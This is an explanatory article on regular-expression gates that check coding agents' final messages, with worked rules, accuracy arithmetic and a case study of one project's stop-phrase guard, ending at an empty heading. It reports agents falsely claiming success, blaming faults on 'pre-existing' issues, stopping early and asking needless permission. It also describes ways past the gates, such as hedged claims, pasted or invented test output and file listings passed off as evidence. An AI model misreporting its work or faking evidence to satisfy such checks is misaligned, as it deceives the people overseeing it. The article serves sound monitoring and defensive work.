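# Regular-expression gates on AI responses: what they catch and what they miss

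## What is a pattern gate on a model's responses?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants, writes text in reply to a request. Many operators (the companies or individuals who run such a system) check that text before it reaches the user. This is called output filtering, which *Beyond Training* (2026) defines as a layer between the model and the end user that inspects what the model wrote and blocks or modifies content that violates a documented policy. The operator can have a second model inspect the text, have the first model grade itself, or write fixed rules that always give the same result on the same text.

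A response gate is a check that runs on a finished response and determines whether the user gets it. A pattern gate is a response gate that uses fixed rules, comparing the response with a list of text patterns. Each pattern, together with its exemptions and the part of the text it applies to, is called a pattern rule.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI systems that act as well as talk, reports that most output filters look for harmful content. Operators also use pattern gates to catch work that is poor rather than harmful: flattery, needless requests for permission, or false success (a report that a task is done when it is not). These failures matter most with agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and use other software over many steps. The user of an agent often reads little besides its closing message.

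### From the model to the user

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and write four tests. The agent fixes the bug, writes one test, and ends its response by asking whether to continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the end of a response triggers a `Stop` event. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that the operator can attach a script to this event. The script receives the final message, compares it with the patterns, and either allows or blocks it.

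A gate can do more than pass or block. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design record for software that connects websites to language models, provides for five outcomes:

- Deliver: the response goes on unchanged.
- Redact: the gate rewrites part of it, for instance by masking a password or access key that the model has repeated.
- Block: the calling program gets an error in place of the response.
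- Retry: the software asks the model again and checks the new response. Netresearch allows one retry.
- Send to a person: the response waits for someone to approve it.

Simpler gates offer fewer outcomes. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, part of its free NeMo Guardrails library, can only replace a matching response with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." That refusal suits a leaked document but would be useless to the user waiting for three more tests. Claude Code's `Stop` event works more like a retry. A block prevents the agent from stopping and sends it back to work, with the script's output as both the reason and the repair message.

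The gate's position among the other components also matters. Netresearch first placed its gate at the outermost point, just before the response reached the caller. The company moved it inward a day later because another component was saving the unredacted text to a 24-hour cache before the gate ran, so the secret was masked in the caller's response but not in the cached copy.

Chat products usually stream text, showing words as the model produces them, so a check on the finished response comes too late for words already on the screen. In OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the safe default is to hold everything until all checks finish, which makes users wait longer. NVIDIA warns developers that with streaming on, objectionable text may already have gone out when the error arrives, and Netresearch's gate does not cover streamed responses at all. Operators can get this wrong about their own gates.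 In *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates*, hexisteme (2026) writes that the user sees only the final, corrected response. But Anthropic documents a separate event that runs while the agent's text streams to the display, whereas `Stop` fires only once the response is complete. A user may well read the first version before the agent corrects it.

If a gate's `Stop` script crashes or times out, Claude Code lets the response stand. Operators can choose to block on failure for many other events, but Anthropic excludes `Stop` from that setting, reasoning that sending the model back to work cannot fix the script.

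### Checks on input and on actions

Similar rules can run at other points, and people often call all of them guardrails. Claude Code has an event for each of the main points, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* divide them in much the same way.

| Check | Text it examines | When it runs | Effect of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The user's request | Before the model starts | The request never reaches the model |
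| Action check | A command or tool call the agent proposes | Before the action happens | The action does not happen |
| Response gate | The model's finished message | After the work | The user gets a changed message, a later one or none |

Input checks can look a lot like pattern gates on a model's responses. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example from a maker of workflow software, has a model sort user-submitted text into safe, review or block. Fixed rules then override the model whenever the text contains an email address, a phone number or a banned keyword. In one example, the model labels a friendly product comment safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The rules run after the model, but they examine the user's text rather than the model's response, so this is an input check.

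An action check tests text such as shell commands instead of a model's responses. Anthropic's standard example is a script that refuses any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Commands follow a strict grammar and can be written in only so many ways, but even so, `rm -fr` does the same thing and would get past that script. English prose has far more ways to say the same thing, so success rates measured on commands, including some of the published measurements of rule-based checks, are weak evidence about responses.

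An action check can prevent the folder from being deleted, while a response gate can only block the message that reports the deletion afterward. A response gate also may not cover every message in a system. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, output checks run only on the agent that produces the final output, so messages passed between other agents go unexamined unless the developer adds more checks.

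### What a regular expression matches

Pattern rules rely on regular expressions, a compact notation that programmers have used for decades to search text. A regular expression describes a set of strings, and a program can test whether any of them occurs in a given response. Here is one for the coding agent's question:

`\b(should|shall|can) I (continue|proceed|keep going)\b`

The brackets and vertical bars list alternatives, so three openings and three endings give nine phrases. The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word. NVIDIA illustrates it with `\bpassword\b`, which matches "password" but not "passwords" or "mypassword". A separate setting makes the program ignore capitalization.

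The pattern catches this sentence:

> The parser is fixed. Should I continue with the tests?

It misses this one:

> The parser is fixed. Want me to keep going with the tests?

Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, a reference page on coding agents that avoid work, gives "should I continue?" and "want me to keep going?" as examples from a real phrase-matching script. If a pattern has only the first wording, the operator can add the second. The model can then ask for the same permission by writing "The tests are next, if you'd like them", which shares no key phrase with either.

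The opposite error, a false match, is just as easy to produce. If a user asks for a confirmation prompt in an installer, the agent might report, "The installer now asks 'Should I continue?' before it overwrites a file." The pattern matches even though the agent is describing finished work and isn't asking the user anything. Gates can include exemptions for cases like this, such as a rule to ignore text inside quotation marks.

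### Three meanings of drift

People who write such rules often say they are guarding against drift. The word has at least three uses, which imply different causes.

One is change from outside. An operator who rents a model over the internet sends requests to a fixed name, and the provider can change the model or its settings while keeping that name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for the unintended changes that result, which can break an application. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) divides the causes into version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, such as the safety filters or default settings, and product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a team that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart,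 and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Changes can also go unnoticed for days. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes developers reporting in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style. Word spread through developer forums about a week after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

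Drift can also mean that a model gradually stops following its instructions during one long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role, and cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested explanation is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows. In a small demonstration in *Drift No More?* (2025), a Llama model with eight billion parameters broke its word limit in the second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder in the fourth.

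It is less clear how far this applies to coding agents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open-weight models, all now well behind the best, and found persona drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. Coding conversations generally stayed stable. That is some reason to doubt that a coding agent's bad closing message comes from persona drift, though an agent can lose track of an instruction without drifting.

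The loosest use covers habits that the operator doesn't want but that were there from the first message. For example, hexisteme's gate targets an agent that gathers all the information needed for a recommendation and then asks the user to choose. The author blames this habit on training that rewarded deference. In *LLM Dark Patterns Hooks*, a public collection of scripts for Claude Code, waitdeadai calls such habits "defaults" and includes flattery, false claims of success and repeated requests for permission among them.

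All three kinds of drift can produce the same sentence, "Should I continue?", and a pattern matches only the wording. The gate will block that sentence whether the provider changed the model last night, the conversation has run too long, or the model has always written that way. To fix the problem, the operator needs to know the cause, and finding it requires other evidence, such as old logs or a fixed set of test questions rerun after each update.

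Not all drift leaves a recognisable phrase in the response. A response that exceeds its word limit may contain no suspicious wording, so catching it takes a word counter rather than a phrase list. A pattern gate should therefore target drift patterns, which are recurring departures from the behaviour the operator wants that leave recognisable wording in the response.

### How to count a gate's successes

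Judging a gate takes several numbers. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 responses, of which 20 are failures. The base rate, the share of responses that are failures before any gate acts, is 2 percent. The failure distribution is how often each kind of failure occurs, which here is 12 needless requests for permission, 5 false successes and 3 cases of flattery.

Now the operator installs a gate that catches all 12 permission requests but none of the other 8 failures. Its coverage (also called recall), the share of all failures it catches, is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Suppose it also flags 49 of the 980 good responses, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The gate has then flagged 61 responses. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are really failures, is 12 out of 61, or about 20 percent.

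So a gate that leaves 95 percent of good responses alone can still be wrong four times out of five when it fires. The cause is the low base rate. With coverage c, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the relation is:

precision = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

If a fifth of all responses were failures, precision would rise to 75 percent with the same rules, coverage and false alarm rate.

Real base rates can be low. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished tasks done and concealing errors, and found severe cases in 1.8 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent transcripts. That figure counts whole sessions, which may each contain many responses, and leaves out milder cases, so it is not a base rate for any particular gate. But it suggests that if a rule targets severe overselling, its false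 alarms could far outnumber its true catches, even at a modest false alarm rate.

Coverage depends on the system as much as on the gate. If the same rules were applied to an agent with 20 failures, only 2 of them permission requests, coverage would fall from 60 percent to 10 percent. A coverage figure is therefore of little use for predicting how the gate would perform on another system unless it comes with the distribution of failures behind it.

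The choice of failures to test on also matters. If an operator reads "Should I continue?" in a log, writes a pattern for it and tests the pattern on the same log, it will get a perfect score, but this shows only that the pattern contains no typing error. A fair test needs a held-out set of examples, which the operator puts aside before writing any rules and uses only for testing. This set can include wordings that the rule's author has never read, which will also appear in use.

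## How is a rule made from a failure that has been seen?

To write a pattern rule, the operator usually logs the agent's responses, marks the bad ones, and looks for wording that appears only in those. Often there is none, because an agent that edited the wrong file describes the edit in the same words as an agent that edited the right one. waitdeadai accepts a new script only if the failure it targets has such wording. "The model is wrong" has no textual signature, but claiming success without evidence, or opening with praise, draws on a fairly small vocabulary.

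An operator can wait for failures to turn up or provoke them. In *impossible-tasks*, waitdeadai catalogues jobs that a coding agent cannot do, for instance because it lacks the tool or the access. The theory is that a model given such a job tends to bluff in recognisable wording. waitdeadai rates each proposed rule by how likely it is to flag honest text, and advises building only those rated 3 or lower. The catalogue listed 30 kinds of task, and existing scripts covered 11 of them. Provoked failures are easy to collect, but they don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary work, so they are better for suggesting rules than for deciding which ones matter.

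Software can do some of the rule writing. Anthropic's *Hookify*, a Claude Code plugin with about 60,000 installs, turns a plain-language request or a pattern in past conversations into a rule that warns or blocks. The operator still has to decide what counts as a failure.

### The parts of a rule

Many of waitdeadai's scripts fire when a response matches a regular expression for bad wording and doesn't match any for wording that excuses it. For example, models sometimes write "as we discussed earlier" about a discussion that never took place. One script blocks the phrase unless the response also quotes the earlier text, which in practice means a block quotation or a quoted passage of at least 30 characters. Another blocks academic citations unless the response includes a web link.

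A rule also has to specify how much of the response to search. Flattery tends to come first and requests for permission last, so waitdeadai searches only the first 240 characters for flattery and only the last 320 for permission requests. A narrow window prevents false alarms from phrases the agent quotes in the body of a long response. But the flattery rule misses praise after the first 240 characters, as waitdeadai acknowledges. A false claim of success can appear anywhere, so a rule against it should search the whole response.

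Before matching, the gate should remove trivial variation:

- Lowercasing the text takes care of "ALL TESTS PASS".
- Collapsing every run of spaces and line breaks into one space takes care of a phrase that wraps onto a new line.
- Stripping formatting marks matters because `**All tests** pass` has asterisks in the middle of the phrase.
- Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has many near-duplicates. A standard conversion named NFKC turns a non-breaking space into an ordinary one and splits the joined "ﬁ" that some text has in "fixed". It leaves curly apostrophes alone, so a rule for "I've" needs its own line to straighten them.

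The gate should do all this on a copy, because the user should get the original text and some evidence tests need the line breaks. Normalising doesn't help with other languages, which need their own patterns. waitdeadai's script for completion claims loads separate word lists for English, Spanish and Polish, and operators can add more.

The operator must next decide what happens when the rule matches. A cautious operator starts by logging matches and still delivering the responses, so that false alarms can be counted before they affect anyone. A rule that blocks should also return a reason, since that text becomes the repair message. According to Microsoft's *Agent hooks in Azure SRE Agent*, the documentation for an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, a rejection without a reason counts as approval, so a rule that gives no reason blocks nothing even if its pattern is correct.

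Finally, each rule needs test examples, some that it must flag and some that it must leave alone. A program reruns the rule on them after every change. The most useful examples of good responses are near misses, which share vocabulary with the failure. *groundtruth*, vnmoorthy's gate for unsupported completion claims, has a command that saves any sentence on which a rule misfired as a permanent test. Such tests keep old mistakes from coming back, but measuring coverage requires a held-out set.

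### A rule for "all tests pass"

Suppose an operator finds in the log that an agent wrote "all tests pass" without running them. The operator decides to block that claim unless the same response includes a command and its output. A first version of the rule needs only three patterns.

The claim:

`\ball (the )?tests (now )?pass(ed)?\b`

A negated or conditional claim, which is harmless:

`\b(not|if|until|whether)\b[^.,;:]*\ball (the )?tests (now )?pass(ed)?\b`

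The evidence:

`(?m)^\$ .+\n.+`

A question mark makes the bracketed group before it optional, so the claim pattern matches "all the tests now pass" as well as "all tests passed". In the pattern for negated claims, `[^.,;:]*` matches any run of text without those punctuation marks, which roughly keeps the "not" and the claim in one clause. The evidence pattern matches a line that starts with a dollar sign and a space, a common way to show a shell command, with at least one line of text below it.

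The gate makes a normalised copy of the response and deletes every stretch that matches the negated pattern. It then searches what is left for the claim. If it finds one, it searches the original response for evidence, and it blocks if there is none. Here is the result for four responses:

| Response | What happened | Claim found | Evidence found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The export bug is fixed and all tests pass." | The agent ran no tests | Yes | No | Block |
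| B. "All tests pass." Below it: `$ pytest`, then `48 passed in 2.1s` | All 48 tests passed | Yes | Yes | Deliver |
| C. "Not all tests pass yet: two fail in the export module." | Two tests failed | No | Not needed | Deliver |
| D. "All tests pass." Below it: `$ ls tests`, then `test_export.py test_login.py` | The agent ran no tests | Yes | Yes | Deliver |

The rule needs an exemption because without one the gate would block Response C, an honest report of failure. The exemption deletes only the negated words, so the gate still checks the rest of the response. Exempting any response that contains "not" would be simpler, but it would let through "Not all tests passed at first. After the fix, all tests pass." with no evidence, even though the second sentence matches the rule.

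The published script *no-vibes* (waitdeadai, 2026) went through a similar repair. It blocks completion words such as "done", "fixed" and "passed" when the message has no evidence. Users reported two ways past it: a hedge followed by a positive claim, and a command in the middle of a message that went on to disclaim the evidence. The script now counts a negation only within its own clause. It also requires evidence to appear near the claim and with an action verb.

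Clause-level exemptions still leave gaps. In "The crash did not return and all tests pass", the "not" is in the same clause as the claim that all tests pass, so the gate would delete the claim and deliver the response. The operator could require "not" directly before "all", but the gate would then block "I'm not sure that all tests pass", which expresses honest doubt.

Response D is false, and the gate delivers it. The command only listed the test files, but it matches the evidence pattern. The operator can tighten the pattern to require a line such as "48 passed", so that D fails. An agent could still run one test file out of twelve, paste a genuine "4 passed", and claim that all tests pass. It could even type "48 passed" without running anything, because the gate reads text that the model wrote.

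waitdeadai accepts some evidence that is easier still to produce, including the words "Verification: passed". A stricter version of the engine rejects thin formulas such as "Implemented and checked." and "Done. Commands run: none." In both versions, as waitdeadai acknowledges, the evidence shows that the message has the required form and doesn't prove that the work happened. A sample rule from Microsoft makes the same point by accident. It demands that every response end with "Task complete." The agent answers a question with just "4", the rule rejects the response, and the agent adds the marker. Nothing in that exchange checked whether 4 was right.

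### Rules that also read the session record

The worked rule can also block true statements. If an agent runs the full test suite, sees it pass, and closes with only "All tests pass.", the gate will block the message. A script could avoid this mistake by checking the record of the session, since the message alone doesn't show whether the tests ran. Claude Code gives a `Stop` script the path to a file that records the commands the agent ran and their results, and Microsoft's agent provides a transcript in much the same way. Anthropic warns that the file may not yet contain the final message when the script runs, so the script should take that message from its separate field and use the file for what came before.

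vnmoorthy built a gate on this record. It has eight patterns for claims, such as "the bug is fixed", and 21 that exempt harmless uses. After finding a claim, it searches the tool results from the same turn for evidence: a passed test command, a successful build or type check, a web request that succeeded, or a search that finds newly written code. In the author's demonstration, an agent without permission to write files asked for approval and ended with "Done." anyway. The record held no successful action, so the gate blocked the response, and the agent's next message admitted that all its attempts to write the file had failed.

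A file listing isn't among the kinds of evidence that vnmoorthy describes, so response D should fail here, and the bare but true claim should pass. This is still a test of form, but on better material, because the agent can't invent a result in the record as it can in its prose. However, a test command that finishes without an error counts as evidence even if it checked nothing, as vnmoorthy concedes, and a successful type check doesn't show that any test passed.

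vnmoorthy tuned the exemptions by running successive versions over the same 1,272 turns from 50 of one user's sessions. The first version flagged 30 passages, mostly from academic writing, such as "the paper is ready". A later one flagged 5, and the last flagged one at most. This is decent evidence that the gate seldom interrupts that user without cause. It tells an operator nothing about coverage, because vnmoorthy doesn't report how many unsupported claims those turns contained. A gate that never fired would have scored just as well.

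The record can also help separate a needless question from a reasonable one, since "Which would you prefer?" is fair before the agent has looked into anything. hexisteme therefore blocks such a question only when the response contains a phrase like "up to you" or "depends on your" and the session has at least two tool-use entries.

That second condition is weak. The script counts a tool call and its result as separate entries, so reading a single file meets it. The script also counts entries over the whole session instead of the current request. An hour into a long session, the condition will almost always hold, so the rule will in effect match phrases alone.

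The published script has a more basic fault. It would never block anything, because it looks for the conversation in a field named `messages`, which does not appear in Anthropic's description of what a `Stop` script receives. The script would find an empty response, match nothing, and allow it. The line that counts tool calls also contains a programming error that the script converts into a count of zero, with the same result. Testing the script on one example that the rule must block, in the format Claude Code really uses, would have exposed both errors. Without such a test, a broken gate is easily mistaken for an agent that follows the rule, since nothing is blocked in either case.

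hexisteme has another rule that reads the user's message as well as the response. It targets an agent that gives way as soon as the user objects. The rule fires if the user wrote something like "that's wrong", the response has a phrase like "you're right" or "good point", and the response has no word such as "verified", "calculated" or "source". The exemption is about form again: "You're right, I misread the source" gets through, whether or not the agent looked at the source a second time.

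### Why the matching engine matters

Two regular-expression engines can take very different amounts of time to reach the same answer. Python, JavaScript and many other languages use backtracking engines, which try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, go back and try another. For example, the pattern `^(a+)+$` matches a text made of one or more groups of one or more a's. It can't match 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark, but a simple backtracking engine may try all 2^29 (about 537 million) ways of dividing the a's into groups before it gives up. Each additional "a" doubles that number.

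The pattern `(\w+\s*)+`, a natural way to write "some words", has the same flaw and is more likely to appear in a real rule than a pattern for rows of a's. The damage is easy to overlook in a response gate. The user waits until the script reaches its time limit, and then the response goes out unchecked. For most Claude Code events, that limit is 600 seconds unless the operator changes it.

Google's RE2 library and similar engines avoid the problem by reading the text once and following all possible matches at the same time. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, whatever the pattern. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy*, which checks requests on their way to a model, uses such an engine so that a customer's badly written pattern can't slow down the gateway.

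RE2-style engines lack backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text, and lookaround, which sets a condition on neighbouring text. In a backtracking engine, `(?<!not )all tests pass` matches the claim only where "not " doesn't come before it. In an RE2-style engine, that exemption has to be a separate pattern, and ordinary code combines the two. The "tests pass" rule above follows that design, and all three of its patterns run in an RE2-style engine. This restriction hardly matters for a gate, since a separate exemption is easier to read and test.

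### Streamed text

The "tests pass" rule also needs the whole response. The claim may come in the first line and the test output in the last, so the gate can't detect that evidence is missing until the last line arrives.

As a compromise, systems that stream text can check it in pieces. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default piece is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The software includes the last 50 tokens of each piece in the next check, so that a phrase split between two pieces still matches. By default, the user receives each piece before it is checked, so a match only cuts off the rest of the response. The operator can have each piece checked before it is sent, which prevents unchecked text from reaching the user but delays every piece. Amazon checks before sending by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter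 content*.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives an average wait for the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off, a difference users will notice. The longest waits were 0.93 and 7.42 seconds. The faster figures come from the setting that shows text before checking it, so the comparison is between almost no protection and full protection. Checking each piece before release should result in a wait somewhere in between.

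Checking a response in pieces works for a rule against a short forbidden string, such as an access key, but works badly for a rule with an exception, such as one that blocks a claim unless the response includes test output. If the test output comes 300 tokens after the claim, no single check covers both, and the gate will cut off an honest response. An operator who wants such a rule has to hold back the whole response until it is checked or accept that the user may read a false claim before the correction arrives.

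Claude Code's `MessageDisplay` event, which fires before text reaches the screen, has a similar limit. Claude Code holds each batch of finished lines until the operator's script returns, and the script can replace the text, so it can mask a password. But the script can't block the message, the model never receives the replacement, and if the script fails, the user sees the original text.

### Rules learned from a model's own errors

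So far a person has had to notice each failure and choose a pattern for it. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, automated both steps for tasks where a program can decide whether an output is valid. They observed that a given model repeats a few of the many errors it could make. Their algorithm, PALLA, produces prefix filters, which are short Python functions, some only a single regular expression, that read the beginning of an unfinished output and report whether it has gone wrong or is likely to.

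The algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect between 50 and 500 outputs from the model, depending on the task, without any filters.
2. Run a checker, such as a compiler, to separate the valid outputs from the invalid ones, and group the invalid ones by type of error where the checker reports it.
3. Show each group, along with valid outputs, to another language model (here GPT-5.4-mini) and ask it to write filters.
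4. Test each filter. It has to catch errors from its group and leave valid outputs alone. If it fails, return it to the writing model with the reason, and discard it after a fixed number of attempts.
5. Generate new outputs with the filters running, collect the errors that remain, and repeat. The experiments used three rounds.

This is the procedure a careful operator follows by hand, except that the compiler replaces the person who marks the log. The filters also run differently. As soon as one fires, the software abandons the output, sets the probability of that beginning to zero, and samples again. This requires control over how the model picks each token, which Kim and colleagues had because they ran the models themselves. An operator who rents a model over the internet generally doesn't have that control.

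A strictly sound filter would flag only beginnings that no continuation could rescue. For many checkers no algorithm can guarantee this, so Kim and colleagues settled for distributional soundness. A filter is distributionally sound within ε if

Pr(the output is valid and the filter flags it) ≤ ε

where the output comes from one particular model working on one particular kind of task. They set ε at 1 percent, and held filters to the same limit on a separate collection of valid solutions.

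This definition permits a learned filter that rejects any output starting with blank space, although many correct TypeScript programs start that way. The filter is harmless for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, because its outputs that start with blank space are almost always empty functions that don't compile. Gemma 3 12B often puts a line break before a correct solution, so the same filter would reject most of its outputs.

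Distributional soundness resembles a limit on the false alarm rate, but it counts misfires as a share of all outputs instead of valid ones. If only 16 percent of outputs are valid, a 1 percent limit allows a false alarm rate of about 6 percent. The samples are also small for such a tight limit. For MLIR, a language used inside compilers, the researchers learned from 50 outputs, and a filter that never misfires in 50 trials could still have a true misfire rate of nearly 6 percent. The separate collection of valid solutions partly makes up for this.

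The researchers tested five models on four tasks. The table gives the share of each model's errors caught by its own filters and the share caught by filters learned from other models.

| Task | Own filters, lowest to highest | Own filters, average | Other models' filters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions that compile | 49–85% | 69% | 24% |
| Valid, drug-like molecules | 45–74% | 57% | 14% |
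| Summaries without private details | 56–95% | 83% | 68% |
| TypeScript functions that compile | 4–99% | 69% | 65% |

The three most active of Qwen2.5-7B's 20 filters for MLIR caught 52 percent of its errors. One of them, a regular expression that lists three operators that don't exist in the language, fired on 35 percent. The low figures for MLIR and molecules in the last column mean that a rule list made for one model may miss most of another model's errors. The TypeScript figure looks better than it is, because filters that suit one model misfire on another, as the blank-space filter does.

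With the filters running, far more outputs were valid. On MLIR, the valid share of Qwen2.5-14B's outputs rose from 27.5 percent to 71 percent, and in one TypeScript case the share rose from 16 percent to 70 percent. Given ten attempts at each of 50 programming problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 with the filters and 16 without, so the filters didn't simply push models towards trivial code that compiles. Outputs took 27 to 61 percent more tokens on average for the three tasks other than TypeScript. On TypeScript, Qwen2.5-1.5B needed about ten times as many tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B about five times. Llama tended to go wrong near the end of an output, so each rejection threw away nearly finished work.

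Blocking one kind of error also made others more common. Before any filters, 260 of 500 TypeScript outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with the same syntax error. After one round of filtering, only 7 did, but another error had risen from 23 cases to 51. An operator who adds a rule should expect a similar shift and read the logs again afterwards.

The method needs examples of failures. Gemma wrote valid TypeScript 95 percent of the time, which left 25 bad outputs, and the filters learned from them caught 4 percent of its errors. All five models are small and well behind today's best. A stronger model would fail less often, so an operator would need a much larger log to find the same number of examples.

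Some errors also can't be recognized from how they begin. If `list.printAll` is valid and `list.print` isn't, a filter can't reject the bad command without also rejecting the start of the good one. This problem is especially severe for the "tests pass" rule, because however a response begins, the evidence may still appear later. A learned version of that rule would have to run on the finished response.

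The task closest to a response gate is summarising conversations with a personnel department without including names or contact details. The outputs are ordinary prose, and the learned patterns look like ones people write, such as the phrase "approved by" followed by a capitalised name. These filters caught 83 percent of leaks on average in conversations that Kim and colleagues had kept out of the learning set. They also transferred well between models, apparently because English has a limited number of common ways to introduce a name. Checking was easy, though, because the dataset already listed the private details and the checker only had to search each summary for them. A checker for false claims of success could rerun the tests, but no such program exists for flattery or needless questions, so someone still has to read the responses and mark the bad ones.

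## What did a phrase gate catch in one large coding project?

In March 2026, Ben Vanik, a maintainer of the open-source compiler project IREE, ran a pattern gate on Claude Code and later published its counts. He worked with Stella Laurenzo, the senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. At their busiest, they had more than 50 agent sessions open at once, each meant to work alone for half an hour or longer. If an agent stopped early, its work sat idle until someone noticed, so Vanik wrote a `Stop` script, the stop-phrase guard, to send those agents back to work.

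On 2 April, Laurenzo filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The guard's counts come from the accompanying analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Vanik posted as benvanik. Claude Opus 4.6, the model they were complaining about, wrote that analysis from 6,852 of the team's session files.

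### How the guard worked

The published script has 49 patterns, and all but one are plain phrases with no wildcards or alternatives. The script searches the whole final message, ignoring case. It has no exemptions and doesn't look for evidence. Each phrase has its own repair message. For "want me to keep going", the message is "Do not ask. Keep going." For "pre-existing", the message is that every test passes in the shared code, so the agent's own work must have caused any failure.

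The script checks for phrases in a fixed order and stops at the first match. It checks for disowned faults first and requests for permission last, so if the agent calls a failure "pre-existing" and then asks "should I continue?", the script counts only the disowned fault. It also blocks at most once per turn, to avoid trapping the agent in a loop. If the agent goes back to work and then stops with a different excuse, the script neither blocks nor counts the second stop. Vanik confirms in the script's comments that the user has already seen the first message by the time the script runs.

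### The published counts

The headline figure is 173 matches in the 17 days after 8 March. The analysis breaks them down like this:

| Category | Matches | Example phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning a fault | 73 | "not caused by my changes", "existing issue" |
| Seeking permission | 40 | "should I continue?", "want me to keep going?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point", "natural checkpoint" |
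| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "known limitation", "future work" |
| Blaming the session's length | 4 | "continue in a new session", "getting long" |

These rows add up to 149, which leaves 24 of the 173 matches without a category. A separate daily log adds up to 176, more than the total, even though its label restricts it to the IREE projects. The log peaks at 43 matches on 18 March and has no entries for 9 to 13 March. The gap could mean the agents behaved well, few were running, or the guard was off.

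The differences are small, but they suggest that nobody reconciled the figures before publication. It is also unclear how Claude got the figures, because the published script doesn't write a log. Every repair message starts with "STOP HOOK VIOLATION", so Claude may have searched the session files for those words. The published script also doesn't exactly match the table. It sorts phrases into four groups instead of the table's five, and none of its patterns would match "natural checkpoint".

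### Were the matches real failures?

Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the guard with 173 catches and "zero false positives", but Vanik's analysis contains no measurement of false positives. Measuring them would have required a person to read the 173 messages and decide which ones were failures, and nobody did that.

False matches are easy to construct from the published list. "This function is getting long, so I split it" would trigger the guard. So would "The test failed before my changes and passes now", which is a report of success.

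The largest category is harder to judge, because whether "this failure is pre-existing" is an excuse depends on whether it is true. Vanik's rule treats the claim as always false. That may be reasonable for a project that tests every change before accepting it, although with dozens of agents at work, one could run into a fault that another had just introduced. In a Hacker News discussion under a post by bcherny (Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic), one user described a script that interrupts the agent whenever "pre-existing issue" appears, because "it's never pre-existing". Another replied that Claude had used the label correctly in his projects. An operator can usually settle a case by running the failing test on the code as it stood before the session.

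A gate can match many times without ever catching a real problem. In *Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist*, Carter describes auditing a large set of Claude Code checks against their own logs and finding about 8,000 firings without one true catch. Those checks covered actions as well as responses, so the result doesn't show how well Vanik's guard performed. But Carter learned this only by reading the logs, and someone would have to do the same to learn how many of the 173 matches were correct.

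Nobody counted the failures that the guard missed either, so its coverage is unknown. The analysis allows a rough comparison with the faults that the user caught. Its figures for file edits imply about 97,000 tool calls between 8 and 23 March, so the guard matched 1.5 times per 1,000 calls, while the user interrupted the agent 5.9 times per 1,000. Many of those interruptions were probably for faults that no closing phrase would reveal. For example, a third of the agent's edits were to files it hadn't recently read.

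### The zero before 8 March

According to the analysis, the guard had no matches before 8 March "in the entire history". The 173 looks dramatic compared with this zero, but the zero is weak evidence.

Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which an agent had used it. The analysis describes the guard as unnecessary during the earlier, better period, so there may have been no script to match anything then. The published version also reads the agent's message from a field that Anthropic added to Claude Code in the second half of February, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.47*. Without that field, this version allows every response, so it could have caught nothing in January or early February. An earlier version might have read the session file instead.

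The zero would be stronger evidence if someone had run the finished list over the old session files, but the analysis doesn't mention such a search. For much of the period, few logs remained to search. Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, and the February logs contain only 1,498 requests to the model, compared with 119,341 in March. The February logs also look incomplete, because the team typed 5,608 prompts that month and a prompt normally causes at least one request. March had about 1.4 matches per 1,000 requests. At that rate, the February logs would contain about two matches, so finding none wouldn't be surprising.

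The first week of March would be a much better test. The team sent 11,721 requests on 7 March alone, which should give about 17 matches at the same rate. If a search of that day found none, the agents' wording changed suddenly.

Even then, the comparison would favour the earlier period, because the phrases came from the later one. The list would miss an agent that dodged work in February using other words. The oldest sessions also predate Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and Kim and colleagues' filters showed that a list made from one model's errors can fit another model poorly. It would be fairer to write the list from one week of March and then count its matches in February and in a different week of March.

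The analysis also counts how often the user corrected the agent for disowning a fault, which doesn't depend on the phrase list. There were 6 corrections before 8 March and 13 afterwards, so the behaviour did occur in the good period. The analysis elsewhere counts 7,348 prompts before that date and 3,975 after it. If those counts apply here, the rate of corrections rose about fourfold, which is believable but based on only 19 corrections.

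### Reduced thinking and Anthropic's explanation

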